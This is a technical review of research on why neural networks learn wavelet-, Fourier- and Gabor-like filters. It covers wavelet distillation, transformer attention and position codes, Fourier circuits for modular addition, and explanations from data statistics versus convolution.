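Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, start from a network that someone has already trained to make predictions. Their method leaves that network unchanged and looks for a wavelet in which its predictions depend on only a few coefficients. Training adjusts h to reduce the sum of these terms:

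| Term | Small when |
|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | The transform loses no information about the input |
| λ × sum of absolute coefficients | A few coefficients describe the input |
| (Σh − √2)² and (Σg)² | h and g have the sums required of a wavelet |
| (Σh² − 1)² and squared errors in the equations for shifted copies and for \|H(ω)\|² + \|H(ω + π)\|² | The wavelet is orthogonal |
| γ × sum of absolute attributions | The network's prediction depends on few coefficients |

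An attribution measures how strongly a coefficient affects the prediction. Ha and colleagues use the slope of the network's output with respect to the coefficient. For example, if a network computes 2·(x₁ − x₂)/√2 from the samples x₁ and x₂, its slopes with respect to the raw samples are √2 and −√2, and their absolute values add up to about 2.83. In the Haar transform, the difference coefficient is (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so the slopes are 0 for the average coefficient and 2 for the difference coefficient, and their absolute values add up to 2. The last term therefore favours the Haar transform, even though the network's output is the same in both cases.

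Ha and colleagues used the ten-weight wavelet Daubechies 5 to define the rule that the network had to learn. The inputs were 64 independent Gaussian numbers. The target was twice the sum of three wavelet coefficients from one scale, plus a little noise. They trained a small network on 50,000 examples until it explained more than 99% of the variance on new data.

The inputs are white noise, which looks the same in every orthogonal wavelet, so the planted wavelet can't be recovered from the inputs alone, as in the extreme case of Tai and E's experiment. All the information about it has to come from the network, so the test isolates what the attributions contribute.

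The search started from three filters: Daubechies 5 with added noise, Symlet 5 and Coiflet 2. The runs from Daubechies 5 and Coiflet 2 reached wavelets that Ha and colleagues could not distinguish from the planted one in a plot. The run from Symlet 5 also moved considerably closer to the planted wavelet. Their distance measure ignored circular shifts and left-right reversal, so a match means that the search recovered the same function, but not necessarily the same weights in the same positions.

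The result from Coiflet 2 is the most convincing, because that filter differs from the correct one, Daubechies 5, in both length and frequency response. The run from Daubechies 5 with added noise started close to the answer. Symlet 5 passes every frequency exactly as strongly as Daubechies 5, so the run from it only had to learn the phase. None of the runs began with a random filter. Ha and colleagues observe that the penalties for breaking the wavelet conditions stay near zero if the search starts from a known wavelet and γ isn't too large.

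A bigger problem is that they chose the values of λ and γ that brought the result closest to the planted wavelet, which is impossible when the correct wavelet is unknown. The search from Symlet 5 succeeded only with large values of λ, and the search from Coiflet 2 only with small ones, so someone who tried both starts with the same λ could get two different wavelets and have no way to tell which was right.

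The strong effect of λ is surprising because, for white noise, the expected sum of absolute coefficients is the same for every orthogonal wavelet, so this term shouldn't favour any of them. It could have an effect by pulling the filter away from exact orthogonality. The order of the runs may also matter, because each run started from the result of the previous one. The simulation would have tested the whole method if λ and γ had been chosen by a rule that doesn't use the planted wavelet, such as prediction accuracy on new data.

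### From the simulation to cells and galaxies

Ha and colleagues did use prediction accuracy in their two applications. The first concerns how cells take in material by wrapping it in a pocket of membrane. The protein clathrin gathers around the pocket, and a second protein, auxilin, arrives only if the process succeeds. A network predicted the auxilin signal from 40 successive measurements of clathrin brightness. The wavelet they extracted from the network responds to a slow build-up followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists already knew about the clathrin coat.

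A linear model that used the six largest coefficients at each of five scales then predicted auxilin better than the original network did, explaining about a tenth more of the variance than the network's 23.7%. The same linear model with Daubechies 5 explained 19.7%. Five runs gave similar wavelets, and a search that started from Symlet 5 found the same general shape when γ was large. This agreement is reassuring but covers only the broad shape. There are no correct weights to compare with, and even the best model left about three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

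The second application uses maps of how gravity bends the light of distant galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains. Ha and colleagues extracted wavelet filters from a network trained on 100,000 simulated maps and used them to detect and count peaks in the maps. The typical error with these filters was 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the network and 0.0157 for the Daubechies 5 wavelet. Two small edge filters from earlier work gave errors of 0.0126 and 0.0137, but Ha and colleagues kept the earlier histogram settings for those filters, whereas they tuned the range for the wavelets on separate maps.

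The extracted filters looked symmetric and resembled "matched filters", which astronomers had designed earlier to find such peaks. If they are mirror-symmetric, they can't also be exactly orthogonal unless they are Haar filters. Before making the predictions, Ha and colleagues cut the 12 × 12 filters down to the 3 × 3 pixels that contained most of their weight, to match the size of the earlier filters. The cropped filters weren't a complete wavelet transform, so the low error is evidence that they are a good set of small peak detectors, and only indirect evidence for the wavelet they came from.

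## Fourier and wavelet-like patterns in transformers

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which have few or no sliding kernels. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or square patches of an image, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. In each layer, attention heads pass information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the tokens' content. A small network called an MLP then processes each token's vector separately.

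Filter-like weights can occur in three places in a transformer. The layer that turns image patches into vectors is an ordinary set of filters. The positional encoding, which marks each token's position, often consists of sine waves. Attention weights can also look like a filter when plotted against the distance between tokens. For example, a head that always gives equal weight to the last three tokens computes a moving average.

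### Patch filters

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer. The model multiplies the colour values of each image patch by a trained matrix. Each output is a weighted sum over the whole patch, so this is equivalent to a convolution that moves one patch at a time. The paper examines a version with patches of 32 × 32 pixels and 1,024 filters, each with 3,072 weights.

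Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the leading principal components of these filters. The components look like smooth stripes and grids of various widths. The researchers say the components resemble "plausible basis functions" for the fine structure within a patch, but they did not fit a formula to them.

Smooth waves are what one would expect from the principal components of the pixels themselves. *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026) cites the relevant result. If the correlation between pixels falls by a constant factor ρ with each step along a row, the principal components approach cosine waves as ρ approaches 1. With three pixels and ρ = 0.95, the components are proportional to

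(1, 1.02, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1.97, 1).

The corresponding cosine waves are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). These are a blur, a first difference and a second difference, so all three filters can arise without a neural network.

A patch layer that concentrates on the directions in which photographs vary most will therefore have wave-like components. A layer of small Gabor functions scattered over all positions will also have them, because pooling the positions hides where each filter is. The plot can't distinguish these cases, but it does show that training made the filters smooth, since independent random weights would give components that look like noise.

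*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) plots individual filters from ConvMixer, a convolutional network with the same kind of patch layer as a vision transformer. Some filters are Gabor-like, some are coloured blobs or rough edge detectors, and some look like noise. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from them.

Later comparisons, made by eye, suggest that the training data and the training method both affect these patterns. *CLIPPO* (2022) describes a model that receives text as images. Its leading components contain more horizontal, high-frequency patterns than those of models that process text separately, and the patterns become stronger as the share of web text in training grows. They may help to represent letters. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström et al. (2025) observe that DINOv2, which is trained without labels, seems to produce more high-frequency patterns than DeiT III, which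 is trained with them.

Noise also influences the filters learned by image generators that are trained to remove it. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the principal components of patches from 100,000 ImageNet photographs as a reference. Adding noise spreads the variance over more components. The paper concludes that a patch layer with few output dimensions is encouraged to suppress the directions in which noise dominates.

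### Learned position codes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' network also learns a vector for each patch position. After training, nearby positions have similar vectors, as do positions in the same row or column, and larger grids sometimes show a sinusoidal structure. The vectors start with no information about the image's layout, so these patterns must come from training. Other vision transformers use fixed sines and cosines instead. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) notes that these functions are smooth, so nearby positions have similar vectors from the start.

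Some attention heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches. This local attention is less pronounced when a convolutional network processes the image first, so the local heads may perform some of the same functions as early convolutional layers.

### Wavelet-like attention in language models

Many language models use a rotary position code. The network splits the vectors it compares into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares tokens at positions m and n, the score before normalisation is

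score = Σₖ rₖ·cos((m − n)θₖ + φₖ),

where the content of the two tokens determines the strengths rₖ and phases φₖ. The frequencies θₖ are fixed, and each is a constant multiple of the next. The head then turns scores into weights with the softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2024), in *Beyond Position*, argue that heads learn to act like wavelets to overcome the limits of these fixed waves. A fast rotation locates nearby tokens precisely but soon repeats, while a slow one covers long distances but blurs local positions. They studied seven models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Pythia and Mistral families, and published the work at the ACL conference in 2025.

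One study ran transformers on 500 Wikipedia sequences and treated each head's attention weights as a signal over token positions. It divided the signal's Fourier power into low, middle and high frequencies, and also decomposed the signal with a four-weight Daubechies wavelet. In Pythia 12B, low frequencies held 60–80% of the power, and heads differed in how local their attention was.

Several of the results would hold for almost any attention pattern. The wavelet transform is invertible, so the reconstruction error of about one part in ten million is mostly rounding error. Attention weights are never negative, so no frequency can be stronger than zero frequency, and every head is low-pass in that sense. A head's weights also can't form a wavelet, which must average to zero, although later layers could subtract one head's output from another's.

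Ruscio and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out. Across heads, entropy over positions correlated negatively with entropy over frequencies, with correlations from −0.42 to −0.74. They take this as evidence that the models have learned to respect the uncertainty principle, although every signal obeys it. Uniform attention is spread over all positions and has a single frequency, and the reverse is true of attention to one token. A mixture of broad and narrow heads will therefore tend to give a negative correlation whether or not the model has been trained.

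Scale sensitivity is the more informative measure. To calculate it, Ruscio and colleagues kept only half the tokens of a text, recomputed the wavelet coefficients, and subtracted their cosine similarity with the originals from 1. The seven models scored between 0.03 and 0.08, so their patterns hardly changed. But a head that gives nearly all its weight to the first token could also score close to zero without dividing the text into scales.

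As a control, Ruscio and colleagues compared a Llama model (0.038) with three models that use other position codes: T5 (0.627), BERT (0.507) and GPT-2 (0.141). These models also differ in size, training data and architecture, so the position code may not explain the different scores. They describe GPT-2 as having no position code, although the standard version learns one. BERT (0.743) and Llama (0.728) had almost equal frequency selectivity, which measures how far one frequency dominates.

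The best control is a Pythia model at different stages of training.

| Training step | Low-frequency power | Frequency selectivity | Scale sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 77.0% | 0.757 | 0.523 |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 0.230 | 0.617 |
| 143,000 | 59.7% | 0.454 | 0.740 |

The untrained network has the most low-frequency power, probably because random weights give nearly equal scores and so nearly uniform attention. Contrary to the main claim, training made the patterns more sensitive to scale, and Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that the model became more brittle. The final scale sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with their comparison of Pythia models by size, where they report 0.062 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same model they name in this analysis.

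### How much the rotary code builds in

Rotary position encoding can produce local attention by itself. For example, four cosines with amplitude 1, frequencies 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and no phase shift add up to 4 at distance 0, 1.97 at distance 2 and 0.35 at distance 4. After the softmax, the token at distance 0 gets about 8 times as much weight as the one at distance 2 and 39 times as much as the one at distance 4. Without the two highest-frequency cosines, the peak is much broader.

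The architecture sets the range of available scales, and training determines how strongly each head uses each frequency. Ruscio and colleagues' formula has a different angle for each pair of coordinates, which doesn't fit their argument that the rotary code has a single frequency scale. Training the same network with and without the rotary code would show how much the code contributes to the mixture of local and global heads.

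*Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) shows that rotary position embedding can be written as a Haar-like wavelet transform at one fixed scale. But the transform runs along the coordinates of a token's vector, not along the text, so it doesn't explain the attention patterns.

### Modular addition

The most complete match between a transformer and an analytic basis comes from a much smaller task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

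The embedding gives each number a vector with 128 coordinates. Nanda and colleagues treated each coordinate as a signal over the numbers 0 to 112 and took its Fourier transform. With 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies, and any five of them would hold about 9% of the power in a random embedding. In the trained embedding, only six frequencies had significant strength, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers.

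With wₖ = 2πk/113 for frequency k, the network combines the waves for the inputs a and b using the identities

cos wₖ(a + b) = cos wₖa · cos wₖb − sin wₖa · sin wₖb,

sin wₖ(a + b) = sin wₖa · cos wₖb + cos wₖa · sin wₖb.

It then scores each possible answer c by summing cos wₖ(a + b − c) over the key frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

For example, each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 7 becomes 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with those values is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which matches 8 + 7 = 15, or 3 modulo 12.

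With this frequency alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Adding a wave with five cycles around the clock raises the correct answer's score to 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1. Several frequencies are even more necessary with 113 numbers, because a single frequency separates the top two answers by less than 0.002.

The formulas fitted the network closely. The scores cos wₖ(a + b − c) explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. For frequency 14, the two products in the cosine identity had coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6, which have opposite signs, as the identity requires, and nearly the equal sizes it requires.

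Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network depended on these waves by replacing, keeping or removing parts of it. Each row of the table shows a separate change to the trained network. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
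| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the outputs also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the analytic part improved the network, and the discarded parts may have been remnants of memorised answers. By contrast, swapping formulas into ConvNeXt V2 Tiny lowered its accuracy by 17 points.

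Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results for other network sizes and prime moduli. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports sparse Fourier features in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can use the same waves in different algorithms. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, one version with normal attention and the other with attention that gave every token a constant weight. Both versions used cosines and sines to place the numbers on circles, as Nanda and colleagues' network did.

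The version with normal attention followed Nanda and colleagues' method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It requires multiplying values from the two inputs. The other version took the midpoint (x, y) of the two inputs' points on the circle and calculated approximately

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

These values approximate the cosine and sine of twice the midpoint's angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The method needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute. Zhong and colleagues call it the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle.

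On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 7 is (−0.68, −0.68). The formulas give 0 and 0.97, which again point to 3 o'clock. But the midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, even though the sums are 10 and 0. Unlike the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish these pairs.

This weakness distinguishes the two algorithms. The Clock's score for an answer c is cos wₖ(a + b − c), while the Pizza's is the same cosine multiplied by |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%.

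A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it, because its correlation with the other formula is about 0.90 over all inputs and answers. A correlation that high is often treated as a good match between a learned filter and a Gabor function. The difference was clearer in accuracy: with three circles kept, the constant-attention network got 91.4% of the sums right and the normal one got them all right.

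Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, and those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza. The transition between the two was sharp, and it shifted as the networks became wider.

Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of the deeper ones met the criterion for circular embeddings. The criterion is strict because it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a single wave. A network whose components mix two frequencies would fail even if it used very few frequencies overall.

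In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two algorithms are really different. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons. In both designs from Zhong and colleagues, these inputs formed the flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. Two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published gave the same result. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

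Their evidence shows that the two designs are very similar at that stage, but it shows less clearly that the whole computations are the same. They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether the output responds in the same way to small changes in either input. The two designs' results overlapped, but the difference was still "very strong" in the statistical comparison.

A third design receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, which keeps the waves for a and b separate. Its neurons' inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see one family of solutions because they treat the disc as a projection of the torus. Whether or not the solutions are one family, finding sines and cosines in the embedding doesn't show how the network combines them.

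### Numbers in large language models

Large language models also represent numbers partly with waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models a number's internal vector as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper includes the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models use low frequencies for the approximate size of an answer and high frequencies for its modular part, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

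But a peak in the spectrum doesn't show that a model can use the wave. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the Fourier transform of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested. They then trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from each embedding. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

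| Source of the number vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Reading the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
| word2vec (an older word embedding) | Yes | 29 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Yes | Near 0 |
| Transformer trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers | Yes | Near 0 |
| Counts of each number in the training text | Yes | Near 0 |

The last row involves no network. Some numbers, presumably round ones above all, are more common in text than others, and this alone produces the peaks. The fourth row confirms this, because the random replacements kept each number's overall frequency but removed its connection with the surrounding words.

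Fu and colleagues also prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding is a number's last digit plus B times the number of tens. The last digit produces a peak at period 10 whatever B is. But if B is large, numbers with different last digits alternate along the line, so no linear classifier can separate them well.

Interventions give a stricter test, and their results differ between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal vectors that control its answers to additions and subtractions. In Gemma4-12B, copying the values along 22 such directions from one problem into another made the model give the first problem's whole answer in 69–86% of cases. The 11 directions closest to Fourier waves accounted for only 23% of this effect, compared with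 84% in the older Llama3.1-8B. Gemma4-12B loses most of this control over the answer when only the wave-like directions are kept, whereas Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves in their small network without any loss.

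## Why different training methods reach similar filters

Sparse coding, independent component analysis (ICA) and image classification have different objectives, yet all three can produce small, striped filters when trained on photographs. The similarity might come from the photographs, the architecture, the task or the training procedure, and finding similar filters in different networks isn't enough to determine which. For instance, the eight depthwise filters work in two different architectures, but both networks were trained on ImageNet with 7 × 7 kernels. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change one factor while keeping the others fixed.

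| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between pairs of pixels | Noise with the same correlations gives the same filters | Train on such noise |
| Edges and other structure beyond pairs | That noise gives different filters, but artificial images with edges give similar ones | Train on both |
| Convolution | Convolutional networks learn these filters from any data | Train on noise or shuffled images |
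| The task | New labels or a new loss change the filters | Use random labels |
| Penalties and starting weights | The filters differ between penalties or between starts | Repeat training with each |

### Pairwise correlations give waves

In photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are, and much less on where in the image they lie. A ring of four pixels shows what follows from this. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with both neighbours, and a covariance of 0.25 with the pixel opposite. The covariance matrix has the rows

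(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5)
(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25)
(0.25, 0.5, 1, 0.5)
(0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1),

each of which is the row above shifted by one place. A principal component is a pattern that this matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is the variance of the data along that pattern. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0), for example, gives (0.75, 0, −0.75, 0), so this pattern is a principal component with variance 0.75.

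| Pattern | Cycles around the ring | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.25 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 |

All four are sampled sine or cosine waves. The same is true on a ring of any size, because multiplying by such a matrix is a convolution around the ring, and a convolution cannot change a wave's frequency. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) uses this property to analyse how filters form. The values 0.5 and 0.25 affect only the variances. Other covariances that depend only on distance would give the same waves, so the waves reveal little about the images except that their statistics are the same at every position.

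Waves fill the whole patch, so this derivation can't explain a filter that covers only a small part of it. A filter that reads one pixel of the ring has variance 1, the average of the four variances in the table, so a method that looks for the largest variance will never choose it.

But the same correlations can produce small filters when the goal is different. Symmetric whitening divides each wave by the square root of its variance, which removes all correlations while changing the image as little as possible. On the ring, the resulting filter is about (1.24, −0.33, 0.09, −0.33), a positive centre with negative neighbours. *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* attributes the small size of such filters to the symmetry requirement. Bell and Sejnowski compared ICA's edge detectors with tiny centre-surround filters that also came from symmetric whitening.

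Removing noise has a similar effect. If independent noise with variance 0.25 is added to each pixel in the ring, the best linear estimate of a pixel is 0.725 times its own noisy value, plus 0.1 times each neighbour, minus 0.025 times the opposite pixel. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, also rely mostly on nearby pixels when they denoise each pixel, but the reason is disputed. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) attributes this locality to the narrow filters of convolutional networks. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, which needs no convolutional layers. On specialised datasets, the pattern of dependence changed drastically and came to resemble the data's principal components. These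 results favour the data as the explanation, at least for which pixels a denoiser uses.

Whitening and denoising don't explain why learned filters have stripes. If the correlations between pixels are the same in all directions, these two methods produce filters that are also the same in all directions.

### Structure beyond pairs

ICA begins by whitening the data, after which all filters of the same length have outputs with the same variance. It then looks for the filter whose output is least like a Gaussian. To see why this favours small filters, suppose the pixels are independent, with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ (zero for a Gaussian). For a filter with weights wᵢ,

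excess kurtosis of the output = κ · Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)².

The fraction on the right is the inverse participation ratio, a common measure of localisation. It equals 1 when a single weight is nonzero and 1/n when n weights are equal. With 100 pixels and κ = 6, the output of a filter that reads one pixel has excess kurtosis 6. For a wave across all the pixels, the excess kurtosis is 0.09, because a sum of many independent numbers is nearly Gaussian. Searching for non-Gaussian outputs therefore leads to the one-pixel filter. If the pixels are Gaussian, κ is zero and all filters are equally good.

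Neighbouring pixels in photographs are dependent, even after whitening. Short edges correspond roughly to the single pixels in this example, and a filter that picks out one edge is both small and oriented.

Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, tested this with artificial images. They compared the principal components and ICA filters learned from white noise, noise with about the same mixture of frequencies as photographs, natural photographs, and patterns modelled on the waves of activity that cross the retina before an animal can see. They made these patterns by letting activity spread across a grid. Only some points could pass it on, and only if enough of their neighbours were already active. This produced irregular patches with sharp borders.

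ICA learned no structured filters from either kind of noise, but the filters it learned from the artificial patches were Gabor-like and similar to those from photographs. The images therefore don't have to be natural scenes, but they must contain something like edges. When Albert and colleagues changed the patterns by altering the rules for spreading activity, the filters became more or less selective for orientation.

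### Networks with no built-in neighbourhoods

Unlike a classifier, ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian outputs. Ingrosso and Goldt asked whether a classifier would still learn small filters if nothing in its architecture favoured them. Their network was fully connected, meaning that each of its 100 hidden units had a separate weight for every pixel of a 28 × 28 image. This architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

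Each image was smooth Gaussian noise with every pixel passed through an S-shaped function, which pushed most values towards one of two extremes and so created sharp borders. The network had to distinguish images with fine patches from images with coarse ones, and was right more than 98% of the time. About half of the units each became sensitive to one small region of the image, while the rest learned mixtures of a few high-frequency waves.

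As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images. These had the same covariances as the sharp images after the S-shaped step, so the two sets differed only in structure beyond pairwise correlations. The network was almost as accurate on the Gaussian images, but all its units learned mixtures of waves and none became localised. Pairwise correlations and the task were the same in both runs, so they are not enough to produce localised units.

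On a one-dimensional version of the task, a convolutional network learned filters that closely resembled the localised units of a fully connected network. The filters kept the same shape when the kernels grew from 9 to 59 pixels, so kernel size alone does not explain why the filters were small.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out when this happens for a single unit with a ReLU. Early in training, its weights w change at a rate proportional to

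φ(Σ₁w / √(w·Σ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The second term depends only on pairwise statistics and keeps the weights from growing without limit. The function φ depends on how the values of a single pixel are distributed. If φ rises faster than in proportion to its input, a stretch of slightly larger weights outgrows the rest and ends up as a single bump. If φ rises more slowly, it holds large weights back, and the filter spreads out into a wave.

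According to their analysis, φ favours a bump when the pixel values have sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, and a wave when it is sufficiently positive. Excess kurtosis is lowest, at −2, when pixels are always +1 or −1, and Ingrosso and Goldt's S-shaped function produced pixel values close to these. In simulations with 30 different sets of starting weights, the inverse participation ratio was near 1 for negative excess kurtosis and near 0 for positive, and it hardly varied between starts.

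Non-Gaussian data are therefore not enough to produce small filters. In one counterexample that Lufkin and colleagues tested, the data amount to Gaussian images, each multiplied by a random contrast. A filter's output can then have infinite kurtosis, but every filter's output has the same distribution apart from its scale, so a small filter's output is no more non-Gaussian than a large one's. The unit trained on these data learned a sine wave, as their theory predicted.

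ICA and this network can also learn different filters from the same kind of data. ICA learned localised filters from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66 per pixel, while networks trained on data with positive excess kurtosis learned waves. ICA can learn localised filters from data with any departure from a Gaussian distribution, but the network can do so only with a particular kind. The theory is also incomplete because the network's units became localised but not oriented, so it explains why filters are small but not why they have stripes.

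These images were all synthetic. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024), Redman, Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained a fully connected network, deleted the 30% of its weights closest to zero, reset the others to values from early in training, and repeated this ten times, which removed 97.2% of the weights. In many units, the surviving weights clustered in small regions. *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021) had already noted that such clusters look much like the filters of convolutional networks.

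When Redman and colleagues replaced the photographs with Gaussian images that had the same mean and covariance, the surviving weights were scattered with no obvious structure. Deleting weights at random from the network trained on photographs didn't produce the clusters either. So for this method, too, small filters depend on structure beyond the correlations between pairs of pixels. The clusters differed in detail from ICA filters for the same photographs. Redman and colleagues think this may be because the network was classifying images and ICA was not.

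For ordinary image classifiers, the evidence so far comes only from timing. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. It stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the same period in which AlexNet's Gabor-like filters appeared. The filters could have caused the rise rather than resulted from it, since any Gabor-like filter has long-tailed outputs on photographs. Training AlexNet on a Gaussian copy of ImageNet would be a better test.

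Methods that look for the same filters can need very different amounts of data. For inputs with d values, Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ examples to find one non-Gaussian direction in a simple model, while a suitably adjusted form of gradient descent needs on the order of d². For a 16 × 16 patch (d = 256), d⁴ is about 4.3 billion and d² is 65,536. On ImageNet patches, FastICA worked with about d² examples, which they attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are.

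### The argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that the architecture is responsible, whatever the images. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution: a convolution returns a wave of the same frequency, multiplied by a constant.
2. Waves are therefore the natural way to represent the input to a convolutional layer.
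3. A wave extends over the whole image, but a network has to work locally. Multiplying the wave by a window that fades towards its edges gives an oriented band-pass filter, such as a Gabor function.
4. Training makes a network represent as much of its input as it can. Windowed waves do this, so every convolutional layer should learn them, with any data and any learning rule.

The first step is a theorem about the inputs to a convolution, not its kernel. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any kernel, even a random one, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one kernel to another. The fourth step doesn't favor Gabor functions either, because any nine linearly independent 3 × 3 kernels can represent every 3 × 3 patch. Nine kernels that each read a different pixel do this as completely as nine independent Gabor functions. A classifier's loss also doesn't reward complete representation.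 The third step adds the fading window by hand, although a kernel stops at its edge without fading.

Hadji and Wildes fitted Gabor-like functions with round envelopes to the filters in all convolutional layers of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. The root-mean-square error was mostly below 0.1. In AlexNet, the median was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later ones. For comparison, when they added noise to a Gabor-like function, an error of 0.04 corresponded to about 6% noise.

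That comparison is valid only if the learned weights are about as large as the function's. The errors are not stated relative to the size of the filters, and deep layers usually have small weights. Starting weights are commonly drawn with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of weights in a filter across all its channels. In a VGG16 layer with 512 input channels, n is 4,608 and the standard deviation is 0.02. A filter of all zeros would fit such weights with an error of 0.02.

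The size of the weights could also explain why the errors varied. Hadji and Wildes found the smallest first-layer errors in AlexNet, larger ones in ResNet50 and the largest in VGG16, and the same rule gives first-layer weight sizes in that order: 0.07, 0.12 and 0.27. In all three networks, the errors dropped markedly from the first layer to the second. Hadji and Wildes suggest that the first-layer differences come from kernel size, and they take the drop as a sign of more strongly oriented filters. Fitting the same functions to untrained filters, and dividing each error by the size of the filter, would show which explanation is right. Good fits in every layer seem unlikely, because most 3 × 3 kernels in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey looked random or defunct.

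The claim that the data don't matter is based on a 1986 study by Linsker, in which a layered network learned oriented filters from random noise. The network used a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, so the result may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

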